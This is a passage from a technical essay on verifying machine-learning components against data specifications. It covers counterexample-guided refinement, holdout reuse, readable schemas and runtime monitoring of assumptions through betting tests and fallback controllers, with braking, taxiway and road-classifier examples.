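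D and M can share a kind of model, a dataset or the i.i.d. assumption, and how much samples help depends on which they share. For the lender whose formula and population model both assume a straight line, a predictive check of the repayment rate at high incomes, using new loans with known repayments, would be enough to reveal the mistake. The lender doesn't have to suspect its formula in particular, as long as F contains questions about repayment within income bands.

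For a shared dataset, the source of the sample matters. If the road classifier's labellers overlooked wheelchair users, a million new pictures labelled by the same people would match D perfectly, while new labellers would label the pictures containing wheelchair users differently. Unlabelled pictures from customers' cars could not expose the labelling mistake, but they would show that a specification limited to daytime misses a tenth of the driving. These pictures were taken wherever and whenever customers drove, without any influence from M's developers. D's estimate of how often it is dark would then rest on evidence that was not used to build M, which is the kind of evidence D lacked according to the circularity argument.

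The i.i.d. assumption is harder to avoid, because every test in this section relies on it. The probabilities δ and 1 − δ refer to random draws from R, which is the distribution of the data at the time and place of collection. Suppose the developers gather 40,000 pictures in June and test a specification that contains no snow. The specification correctly passes, because there is no snow in June. If M is in use in January, its inputs no longer come from R, and a larger June sample would only give the developers more certainty about the June distribution.

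They can choose the sample with this in mind, for example by collecting pictures over a whole year, and they can keep testing after release. Each new sample shortens the period over which they must assume that nothing important changes. But to rely on M tomorrow, they still need a reason to think that tomorrow's inputs will resemble the latest sample, and that reason must come from what they know about roads, weather and traffic rules.

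## Small specifications refined through counterexamples

Wing's second remedy for the circularity is to check a small data specification by hand and then refine it in rounds, changing D, M or P. Wing gives no example of such a loop in *Trustworthy AI*, but names the method that inspired it, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Researchers developed CEGAR for circuits and programs, where the verifier has access to the complete system, but nobody has a complete copy of unseen data such as next year's traffic.

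### How CEGAR works

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presented the method as a way to verify systems with too many states to examine individually. One of its examples is a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property P is that the light will always eventually turn red again.

1. Abstract: the verifier merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The abstract light can move between two states whenever any of the real states behind them can. Since green changes to yellow, it can also move from "go" to "go".
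2. Check: P fails on the abstract light, which can turn from red to "go" and stay there forever.
3. Replay: the verifier tries to follow this counterexample on the real light. After red come green and yellow, which both count as "go", but then the light turns red. The counterexample is spurious.
4. Refine: the verifier splits "go" into green and yellow and returns to step 2. This time P holds.

If the replay had succeeded, the verifier would have reported a real fault and stopped.

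Here the refinement only rebuilds the original light, but larger systems usually need few splits. Another of the paper's examples has 12 states in four groups (1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12). The machine starts in the first group and can only move from one group to the next, and the property to prove is that it never reaches the last. The abstract machine can pass through all four groups. The replay shows that the real machine can reach only state 9 in the third group, which leads nowhere. The link to the last group starts from state 7, which the machine never reaches. The verifier therefore separates 9 from 7 and 8. The abstract machine now has five groups, compared with 12 original states, and none of its paths lead to the last group, which proves the property.

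If P holds for the abstract light, it also holds for the real one, because every real step has an abstract counterpart and so every real run matches an abstract run. This requires P to be a claim about all runs, since a claim that some run exists might depend on a step that only the abstraction allows. The groups also must not mix states that P treats differently, such as red and green.

For properties whose counterexamples are paths or loops, Clarke and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with a proof or a real fault, because each refinement splits a group of states and no group can be smaller than one state. They tried the method on a Fujitsu processor design of nearly 10,000 lines, which two other tools had failed to verify. After three refinements, the method found an error that nobody had noticed.

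### Brightness and distance

A loop of the kind Wing proposes might look like this. A car has a small network M that decides whether to brake. It receives two numbers: the average brightness b of the camera picture, from 0 to 255, and the distance d, in metres, at which the camera first detects something ahead. P requires M to brake whenever d is 40 or less. The developers took their pictures between April and October, and none was brighter than 200, so they write

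D: 0 ≤ b ≤ 200 and 5 ≤ d ≤ 100.

The verifier first finds that M doesn't brake at b = 0 and d = 20, in total darkness. According to the sensor's data sheet, the electronics add a small constant to every reading, so a working sensor never outputs less than 4. The developers narrow D to 4 ≤ b ≤ 200. (A broken cable might still produce zeros, so the car needs a separate check for that.)

The next failure is at b = 90 and d = 39. The developers could remove it by lowering the limit in P from 40 metres to 30, but a car that travels at 50 km/h and reacts after one second needs 38 metres to stop on a wet road, where it slows at 4 m/s². The lower limit would be enough on a dry road, where the car slows at 7 m/s² and stops within 28 metres. The developers therefore leave P alone and treat the failure as a fault in M.

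M also fails at b = 150 and d = 25. In the training pictures, the camera detected objects in bright daylight from far away, so M had hardly any examples of a bright picture with something close ahead. A colleague suggests that fog could produce this combination, and a test drive confirms it. The developers add foggy examples, along with some near the 40-metre limit, and retrain M. The new M is a different function, so they have to verify it on all of D again, and this time the verifier proves P.

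In January, sunlight on fresh snow raises b to 240. M may now fail to brake for someone 15 metres ahead, even though the proof is still correct. More rounds of verification would not have helped, because the verifier searches only inside D, where b is at most 200.

### Judging a counterexample without the real system

In CEGAR, the replay is a computation that anyone can repeat with the same result. The developers of the braking network had to make a judgement based on a data sheet, a calculation and a test drive.

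A test drive can show that a situation occurs, but not that it is impossible. If 299 randomly chosen drives contain no fog, the developers can say with 95% confidence that fog occurs in fewer than 1% of drives. That would not justify removing fog from D, because a crash in fog can kill someone even if fog is rare. A data sheet can give a better reason to remove an input, if it correctly describes the sensor in the car.

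When the developers are unsure whether an input can occur, it is safer to keep it in D. If the input is impossible, they waste time on retraining and may make M worse on other inputs. But if they exclude an input that can occur, no later round will search for failures there.

The developers also had to decide how much to exclude. If they had excluded only the point b = 0 and d = 20, the verifier could have returned b = 0 and d = 20.1 next. CEGAR uses the replay to compute which states to separate, whereas the developers had to work out a general rule, b ≥ 4, from what they knew about the sensor.

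When P limits an error rate, a counterexample is a distribution permitted by D on which M exceeds that limit, not a single wrong answer. Suppose the road classifier errs on 2% of day pictures and 40% of night pictures, and P allows at most 5% overall. D permits any share w of night pictures between 0 and 0.5. The error rate is 2% + 38% × w, so w = 0.5 is a counterexample, with an error rate of 21%. If trip records show that the share never exceeds 0.12, the developers can reasonably narrow D to that limit. M still fails, because its error rate is 5.8% at the usual share of 0.1.

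### Gaps in the first specification

Let R be the set of inputs that will occur in use, and suppose the first specification D₀ contains all of R. If the developers remove a set U that contains no inputs from R, the new specification D₁ = D₀ \ U still contains all of R. The same is true after any number of such rounds. This matches CEGAR, where the first abstraction includes all real behaviour and every refinement keeps all of it.

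But if D₀ omits a real input, narrowing cannot bring it back. Counterexamples can show that D is too wide, but not that it is too narrow. In the braking example, the developers could have avoided this by starting with the sensor's full range, 0 ≤ b ≤ 255, which is just as short to specify and includes the snow. For whole pictures, the equivalent starting point includes television static, so the verifier might return one meaningless picture after another.

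Wing's word "small" could therefore refer to a short description or to a small set of inputs. A short description, such as the sensor's full range, can cover a very wide set. A loop that starts from such a description and only removes impossible inputs stays close to CEGAR.

Alternatively, the developers could start with a small set of inputs, such as one street by day, and extend it step by step. This can also work, as long as the car does not use M outside that set. But the verifier cannot identify what to add, so the developers have to get ideas from accident reports, from people who drive in other conditions, or from monitoring the car after release.

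### Fitting D to M

The developers of the road classifier could also get their certificate by limiting the share of night pictures to 0.078, which would keep the error rate just below 5% for every permitted share. But the only reason to choose 0.078 is that M passes at that limit. The developers would be calculating D from M's results, which makes Wing's circularity problem worse. If they removed every failure this way, D would become the set of inputs that M gets right.

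This can happen without dishonesty. People look for reasons to dismiss a failure, but they rarely ask whether the inputs that M handled correctly are realistic. Suppose M errs on 5% of real inputs, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 10% of the failures they examine as unrealistic. If they examine all the remaining failures in each round and nobody improves M, after seven rounds they will have dismissed over half of the original failures. M's error rate under D will be about 2.5%, while its true error rate is still 5%.

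Several rules would make this harder:

1. Give a reason for every narrowing that doesn't refer to M's output. The sensor's data sheet satisfies this rule, and the limit of 0.078 doesn't.
2. State the reason as a general condition, and apply it to the inputs M gets right as well.
3. Mix the failures with inputs that M handled correctly, and don't tell the reviewers which are which.
4. Publish the first version of D, every later change and the reason for it.
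5. Check the final D on data that nobody used during the loop.

The last rule is a safeguard if the others fail. Once a verifier has proved that M is right on every input in D, M can only err outside D, so

Pr[M errs in use] ≤ Pr[an input in use lies outside D].

If 299 fresh inputs all lie inside D, we can be 95% confident that the probability of an input falling outside D is below 1%. The inputs don't need labels. If the developers removed real failures from D, some fresh inputs will probably fall outside it, unless such cases are rare. For the braking network, the sample would have to include inputs from January.

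### Using the same held-out data in every round

Fresh data are expensive, so developers will be tempted to check each new version of D and M on the same held-out set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* why this can mislead them. Developers who fix the list of versions in advance can correct for the number of tests. In a refinement loop, however, each version depends on the results of earlier tests, so the held-out data have influenced the versions they are supposed to check.

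One way to limit the damage is to measure how much the developers could have learned. Suppose they ask only yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the error rate above 3%?" Before the 20th question, they have received 19 answers, with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible patterns. Each pattern may lead them to a different 20th question. If the held-out data would mislead them on any question chosen in advance with probability at most β, the probability that it misleads them on the 20th question they actually ask is at most 524,288 × β.

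By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one error rate to within one percentage point, with a 5% risk that the estimate is too low by more than that, takes about 15,000 held-out examples. The 20th question in the loop takes about 81,000. The number falls if the developers agree to stop at the third failed check, because at most two of the first 19 answers can then be failures. That leaves only 191 possible patterns of answers, so about 41,000 examples are enough. SparseValidate, one of the two methods Dwork and colleagues propose, uses this idea.

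Their other method, Thresholdout, gives numerical answers. It compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the developers learn only that the held-out average is close to it. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with some random noise, which it can do only a limited number of times. It also adds noise to the comparison, so no single held-out example has much influence on the answers.

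In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the constants in the theorem are large. For 20 questions, two discrepancies and an accuracy of one percentage point at 95% confidence, the theorem requires more than 200 million held-out examples. For a short refinement loop, counting yes-or-no answers is more practical. A public agency that tests many companies' models has a similar problem to the organiser of a machine-learning competition. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions an algorithm that Blum and Hardt devised to keep competition leaderboards accurate.

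The verifier can generate counterexamples without using up held-out data, because it needs only D, M and P. But looking through held-out pictures to decide whether a counterexample is realistic does use them up, and reveals far more about them than a yes-or-no answer would. Neither method helps with distribution shift.

### What Wu and colleagues refined

Wu and colleagues combined CEGAR with a data specification learned by a generative model. Their algorithm refines the verifier's approximation of the sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) that the generator applies to every colour value it outputs. It does not change the specification, M or P.

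Verifiers built for functions made of straight pieces enclose this curve between straight lines. Suppose the input to one sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The curve rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and the verifier uses the straight line between these two points as a lower limit. At an input of 2, the line allows an output as low as 0.741, although the true value is 0.881. The verifier may therefore report a counterexample that the generator cannot produce, in which the sigmoid outputs 0.75 at an input of 2.

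The algorithm detects the mismatch by computing the real sigmoid. It then replaces the single line with two that meet on the curve at the input where the mismatch occurred, and runs the verifier again. It adds at most 30 such bounds in the first round, and the limit doubles each round. If a counterexample agrees with every real sigmoid, the algorithm reports it as a true failure of the joined network. This is ordinary CEGAR, since the generator and M together form a complete system that a computer can replay.

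The main experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The generators had learned to slant the digits (shear) and add fog to the photographs. For each of the first 100 pictures that M classified correctly, the researchers looked for the largest radius δ of latent values they could certify, with a limit of 20 minutes per attempt. They compared refinement with a single pass of approximation and with a search that kept its first approximation of the sigmoids. The ranges below cover the averages for six pairs of generator and classifier on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10.

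| Data and change | Method | Average certified δ | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, shear | Single pass | 0.080–0.104 | Not reported |
| MNIST, shear | Search | 0.106–0.139 | 8–76 seconds |
| MNIST, shear | Search with refinement | 0.118–0.157 | 84–192 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, fog | Single pass | 0.120–0.219 | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10, fog | Search | 0.154–0.273 | 8–34 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, fog | Search with refinement | 0.172–0.287 | 58–141 seconds |

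Refinement increased the average radius by 5% to 13% compared with the search alone. The times are for the largest radius each method proved, so refinement was also solving slightly harder problems. Giving every MNIST sigmoid a finer approximation from the start produced an average radius of only 0.098 to 0.137. This supports CEGAR's approach of adding detail only where a spurious counterexample shows it is needed.

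The refinement also helped with ordinary norm balls. For one classifier with sigmoid units, it raised the number of certified pictures from 57 to 96 out of 99, but also raised the average time from 136 to 324 seconds.

A further test covered more kinds of change and counted how many of 100 pictures the method could certify.

| Data | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | Average time at δ = 0.5 |
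| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 | 14 seconds |
| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 | 178 seconds |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 | 37 seconds |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 | 136 seconds |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 | 51 seconds |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 | 123 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 | 19 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 | 40 seconds |
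| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 | 256 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 | 11 seconds |

These radii are small. To produce a random change, each generator draws eight latent numbers from a standard normal distribution. A single number lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in 38% of draws, but all eight do so in only about one draw in 2,000. A certificate at δ = 0.5 may therefore leave out most of the changes the generator typically produces, depending on how many of the eight numbers affect the picture.

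The researchers also compared four ways of training a classifier for slanted digits. At δ = 0.1, they certified 62.4% of pictures with ordinary training and 86.6% with a method that prepares the classifier for the expected kind of change. The other two methods, which don't use knowledge of that change, reached 37.0% and 73.8%. Knowing in advance which change the specification contains clearly helps, but the comparison gives no evidence about changes that were included in neither the training nor the specification.

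A person still has to inspect each true failure of the joined network and then retrain either M or the generator. In these experiments, software made all the slanted and foggy pictures, so the researchers could in principle have compared each counterexample with what that software can produce, but no such program exists for real fog. Wu and colleagues leave to future work both human review of the counterexamples and a complete loop of verifying, repairing and verifying again. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, presents the same method and results and leaves the same problem open.

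### What a person can check

A specification is small enough to inspect only if a person can understand everything it refers to and compare each condition with something outside the model. The specification "all pictures that the generator produces with ‖z‖ ≤ 0.1" fits on one line, but it doesn't qualify because it refers to the generator. Even the smaller of the two MNIST generators contains about 316,000 learned numbers, which nobody can check by reading.

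Data schemas often meet this standard. A schema lists the columns of a table with the type and permitted values of each. For a lender, it might require age to be a whole number from 18 to 110 and employment status to be one of five categories. A clerk can check 100 such lines against the law and the application form in an afternoon. Like a box, however, a schema usually ignores connections between columns, so a 19-year-old with 40 years of work experience satisfies it. If a verifier returned this applicant as a counterexample, the lender could narrow the schema by adding that nobody has more years of work than years of life, which is true regardless of M.

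Conformance constraints, which Fariha and colleagues proposed in 2021, describe such connections between numerical columns. A program looks for combinations of columns that hardly vary in the available data and sets limits on them. Suppose that, in the lender's records,

total debt − mortgage − car loan − card debt

averages zero, with a standard deviation of 50 euros. Limits of four standard deviations would give a constraint that this quantity lies between −200 and 200 euros. An applicant with a student loan of 3,000 euros violates it. That doesn't show that M will be wrong about this applicant, but it does show that the applicant differs from those in the records.

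The constraint comes from the same records as M, so it has the same gaps, but people can read it. Someone who knows how people borrow money may notice that the formula omits student loans, a gap they could not find by looking at the weights of a generative model. Learned constraints can also become unreadable, because a hundred constraints that each combine 100 columns have 10,000 coefficients in total.

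Even a short specification is easier to check for false statements than for omissions. An engineer who reads "b is at most 200" can look up the sensor's range and ask what happens between 200 and 255. If D had no condition on brightness because M received only the distance, nothing in D would prompt the engineer to consider snow.

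## Monitoring the specification while the model is in use

A car's software can compare each brightness reading with the limits in D while the car is driving. If D says that b is at most 200 and sunlight on snow produces a reading of 240, the software can detect at that moment that the proof of P no longer applies. The developers then don't have to claim that D will always hold. They can make a weaker claim:

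If the monitored assumptions have held at every moment so far, P holds now.

With monitoring, the system itself checks the condition D in "if D, then P". *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* explains that this check has to wait until after release because nobody can confirm an assumption about the environment until the environment is determined.

### Assumptions that sensors can check

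Seshia and colleagues propose that designers analyse the system to find assumptions A about its environment that are sufficient for P and that the system can monitor efficiently. If a person operates the system, A should also translate into an explanation they can understand.

Their example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects. Suppose it follows another car, both at 20 m/s. If it reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², and the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid a collision. Radar can measure this gap, but there is no sensor for the other driver's intentions.

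Ideally, A would be the weakest sufficient assumption, so that it rules out no situation the system could handle. Seshia and colleagues accept that designers may have to settle for a stronger assumption that is easier to monitor or explain. The rule "the gap is at least 14 metres" is simple, but at 5 m/s the car needs less than 3 metres, so it would cause needless alarms in slow traffic.

Some assumptions also can't be checked early enough. Radar can detect that the car ahead is braking at more than 8 m/s² only once it is doing so, and by then a collision may be unavoidable.

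Deriving such assumptions automatically is still difficult. Seshia and colleagues reported success in simple cases, and the later *Introspective Environment Modeling* solves a simplified version of the problem for planning tasks. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) suggests splitting an assumption into parts that existing monitors can check, because a single monitor for the whole is hard to build.

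### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

A range for each input is of little use for a camera, as it was for the road classifier. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore puts the assumption on the outputs of the network that interprets the pictures. The case study is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. P requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and to keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

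The researchers divided the distances into three ranges and the headings into three, which gives nine possible estimates. They derived the assumption as follows:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft's movements, and check that P holds if every estimate is correct.
2. Let the network output any estimate at any time, and find all the ways in which the aircraft can then violate P.
3. Work backwards from each violation to the last estimate that could have prevented it, and forbid the estimates that lead to the violation.
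4. Forbid any sequence of estimates that is safe from some positions but unsafe from others, if the monitor cannot tell these positions apart.

The sequences that remain form the weakest assumption that a monitor can check from the estimates alone. This monitor has only seven states. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, but TaxiNet estimates that it is too far left. The controller steers right, and the aircraft moves into the right-hand range, heading right. From there, only a left turn is safe. If TaxiNet now outputs "centre, straight", the monitor aborts before the controller can act on the estimate. An estimate of "centre, heading right" is also wrong, but the monitor accepts it because it leads to a left turn.

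With 101 distance ranges instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and took 82 seconds to derive on a laptop. A separate verification tool confirmed that the monitored system with three ranges satisfies P.

This proof needs no description of the pictures, because it allows the network to be wrong in any way. It therefore covers fog, night and a dirty lens, whereas Katz and colleagues' proof for a similar task covered only pictures that their generator could produce. The drawback is that the monitor may abort often. To estimate how often, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured TaxiNet's errors on 11,108 pictures. For both versions of the network they tried, the probability of an abort approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, although more slowly for the more accurate version. With the error rates printed in the paper's appendix, the model aborts after about 15 steps on average. If the pictures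 in use differ from those 11,108, this estimate will be wrong, but the proof of P will still hold.

The proof still depends on assumptions, but they are now about the aircraft. The monitor's seven states correspond to the seven combinations of distance and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. The monitor calculates the current state from the starting position and the commands given since then, so its state will be wrong if a gust of wind pushes the real aircraft sideways. Engineers can check these assumptions against independent evidence, because they can test how an aircraft moves without using TaxiNet's training pictures. The model of the aircraft also ends at the abort, so somebody has to show separately that the aircraft can then stop safely.

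### How long a change goes unnoticed

A monitor with a declared range can catch every input outside it as soon as that input arrives. It takes longer to discover that the environment has changed. If 1% of inputs begin to fall outside the range, independently of each other, the first one appears after 100 inputs on average. The probability that it appears within 300 inputs is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the share is 0.1%, these numbers grow to 1,000 and about 3,000.

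A camera may take 300 pictures in 15 seconds, but they aren't independent inputs, because snow tends to appear in all the pictures from a drive or in none. If 1% of drives are snowy, a car that makes two drives a day may need 150 days to reach 300 drives. A fleet of 1,000 cars makes that many in a few hours, although those drives aren't fully independent either, because a snowstorm affects many cars at once.

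### Betting against the specification

Other assumptions concern frequencies, so no single input can violate them. Suppose D allows at most 10% of pictures to be taken at night, and the developers check one random picture from each drive. The tests for a fixed sample don't suit this task, because repeating them after every picture would eventually cause a false alarm.

Statisticians solve this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets that D is false. The gambler starts with 1 euro and stakes everything on each picture. A night picture triples the money, and a day picture multiplies it by 7/9. If exactly 10% of pictures come from the night, the average factor is

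0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1,

and with a smaller share of night pictures it is below 1. The gambler therefore can't expect to make a profit while D is true, and a large profit is evidence against D. Ville's inequality makes this exact. If D is true,

Pr[the money ever reaches 1/α] ≤ α.

The gambler reaches 1/α euros with a probability of at most α, because otherwise stopping there would give an average of more than 1 euro. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm at 20 euros. The 5% limit covers the monitor's whole working life, so the developers can look at the result after every picture and stop whenever they like.

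If the share of night pictures rises to 30%, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows by about 0.154 per picture on average. If the rise comes at the start, the gambler reaches 20 euros after about 20 pictures. While the share stays at 10%, the same bet loses money on most pictures, and the logarithm falls by about 0.116 per picture on average. If the share rises only after 8,000 pictures, the gambler has almost nothing left by then and needs about 6,100 more pictures to raise the alarm.

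Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid this loss by dividing the initial euro among many gamblers, who each keep their share in cash until a different starting time. The gambler who starts at picture 8,001 has only about a millionth of a euro, but at a growth of 0.154 per picture, that becomes 20 euros after about 110 pictures instead of 6,100. Liu and colleagues prove that the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. They also show that no detector with the same false-alarm guarantee can avoid this growth, even if it knows both distributions.

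The method compares a score for each new input with the scores of a fixed reference sample, so it doesn't need a formula for D. Because the sample only approximates D, the method subtracts a penalty from each bet. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ, where δ bounds the probability that the reference sample is unusually misleading.

They tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with added corruptions, using a classifier's uncertainty as the score. They used 1,000 reference photographs and α = 5%, and the corruption began after 8,000 clean photographs. The median delay before the alarm was 51 photographs, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method. A model that misclassifies 40% of corrupted photographs would still make about 20 mistakes in that time, so a test of this kind can limit the damage from a lasting change but cannot prevent the first accident.

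### What predicted labels can add

If correct answers (labels) arrive during use, a monitor can bet directly on M's error rate, as *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) proposes. Labels are usually scarce, so *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines a few labelled inputs with many unlabelled ones.

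In each round, their method trains a small predictor on the new labelled inputs, applies it to the unlabelled ones and gives the predictions a score, which is higher if more of them are "yes". It repeats this on simulated batches from the original distribution. The gambler's money is then multiplied by

score of the real batch / average score of all batches, real and simulated.

If nothing has changed, the real batch is one more batch of the same kind as the simulated ones, so this factor averages 1. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds however bad the predictor is, as long as the simulated batches come from the right distribution.

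The bet shows only that the data have changed. To tell what kind of change it was, the developers need a further assumption:

- Label shift: if p(x | y) is fixed, a change in the inputs can only come from a change in p(y), because p(x) is the sum of p(x | y) · p(y) over all answers y. More pictures that look like pedestrians then mean more pedestrians.
- Concept shift: if p(x) is fixed, any change must be in p(y | x). The evidence comes from the labelled inputs, which the predictor carries over to the unlabelled ones.

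In one experiment, Tenzer and colleagues tested whether one language model solves more maths problems than another. A third language model judged the answers, and its verdicts were the unlabelled data. These verdicts are evidence about correct answers only if the judge is equally accurate for both models. If it favours one model's style, the test may find a difference even though neither model is better. Similarly, if pedestrians look different at night, a monitor that assumes label shift may report a change in their number. Unlabelled pictures alone cannot show whether that assumption is true.

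### What to do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the system can do something safer than continue to rely on M. A medical assistant can abstain and pass the question to a nurse, if one is on duty. A car can hand over to its driver, but if the driver needs ten seconds to take control, M must drive another 139 metres at 50 km/h in conditions that no proof covers.

A simpler controller can take over faster. *GURU* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module switches from a high-performance but unverified component to a verified fallback when the system approaches the boundary of its safe range. The module has to switch before the system reaches that boundary, while the fallback can still succeed. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the fallback usually performs less well. It might, for example, drive at walking pace using radar.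 The fallback also has its own assumptions, and if it uses the same camera as M, snow on the lens will disable both.

Responses can also be gradual. *Assured autonomy* (2025) suggests restricting the permitted actions after a first serious violation, switching to a cautious policy if violations persist, and requiring human approval if the risk stays high. Its thresholds balance missed detections, false alarms, delays and the reviewers' workload. If each of 1,000 cars runs its own betting monitor with α = 5%, the expected number that eventually raise a false alarm is up to 50, even if nothing has changed.

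If the proof is correct, P can fail only when an assumption fails, so

Pr[P fails] ≤ Pr[an assumption fails without a timely alarm] + Pr[the fallback fails after an alarm].

Sometimes no safe fallback exists. An aircraft moving too fast to stop on the runway has to take off, whatever the monitor reports. For such cases, the developers have to prove P for everything that could happen until a fallback becomes available again, and the crew should check the other assumptions before the take-off run begins. Without that proof, having a monitor doesn't justify letting M control the take-off.

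### Learning from recorded violations

Each recorded violation is a real input that D omitted. In the braking example, a monitor would record the reading of 240 in January, along with the picture and the distance. The developers could then add snowy examples to the training data, extend D to the sensor's full range of 0 to 255, and verify the retrained M on all of the extended D. This is the widening step that counterexample-guided refinement lacks. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes it as closing a loop between operation and design.

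The recorded value shows that the limit was wrong, but the new limit should come from the data sheet. Raising it only to 240 may not be enough, since the next sunny day may produce 245. The records also lack the right answer, so somebody has to label them. After the fallback takes over, they show what M would have done only if M keeps running in the background without controlling the car.

### Monitors that watch the wrong features

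The developers will find only the gaps in the specification that their monitor can detect. If the monitor checks only brightness and distance, it will not flag a new kind of road sign. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) argues that a monitor should observe the operating context, such as the weather, as well as the learned component's outputs.

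A monitor can track the right measurement and still miss a change if its test looks for the wrong kind. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, drew 1,000 reference values from a normal distribution and then increased the standard deviation by half. A test that bets on values becoming higher or lower almost never detected the change within 1,000 new values, because the high and low values cancelled out. A test that bets on values moving away from the middle almost always did. The first test could miss a similar change in brightness in January, when snow makes the days brighter and the evenings are darker. A monitor can split its stake equally between the two bets, and it then raises an alarm no later than when either bet reaches twice the winnings it would need on its own.

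A small reference sample also limits what any test can detect. Kuang and Xia consider a sample of 20 values and a mean that shifts by half a standard deviation. They prove that a test whose false-alarm probability is at most 5% for every distribution has at most a 72% chance of detecting this shift, however long it runs.

Developers often monitor M's own confidence because it is easy to obtain. But if M is as confident in its wrong answers at night as in its right answers by day, monitoring its confidence won't reveal the errors. *GURU* cites earlier research showing that such uncertainty estimates get worse under distribution shift, when an independent check is most needed. The circularity argument applies to this monitor because it relies on M to detect situations M was not built for.

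Developers can test for this before release by giving the monitor inputs that should cause an alarm. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, stress that designing monitors rigorously depends on having data from outside the operational domain. For the road classifier, a few hundred night pictures would show whether its confidence drops after dark. If it doesn't, a monitor that compares the current time with a table of sunset times would work better.
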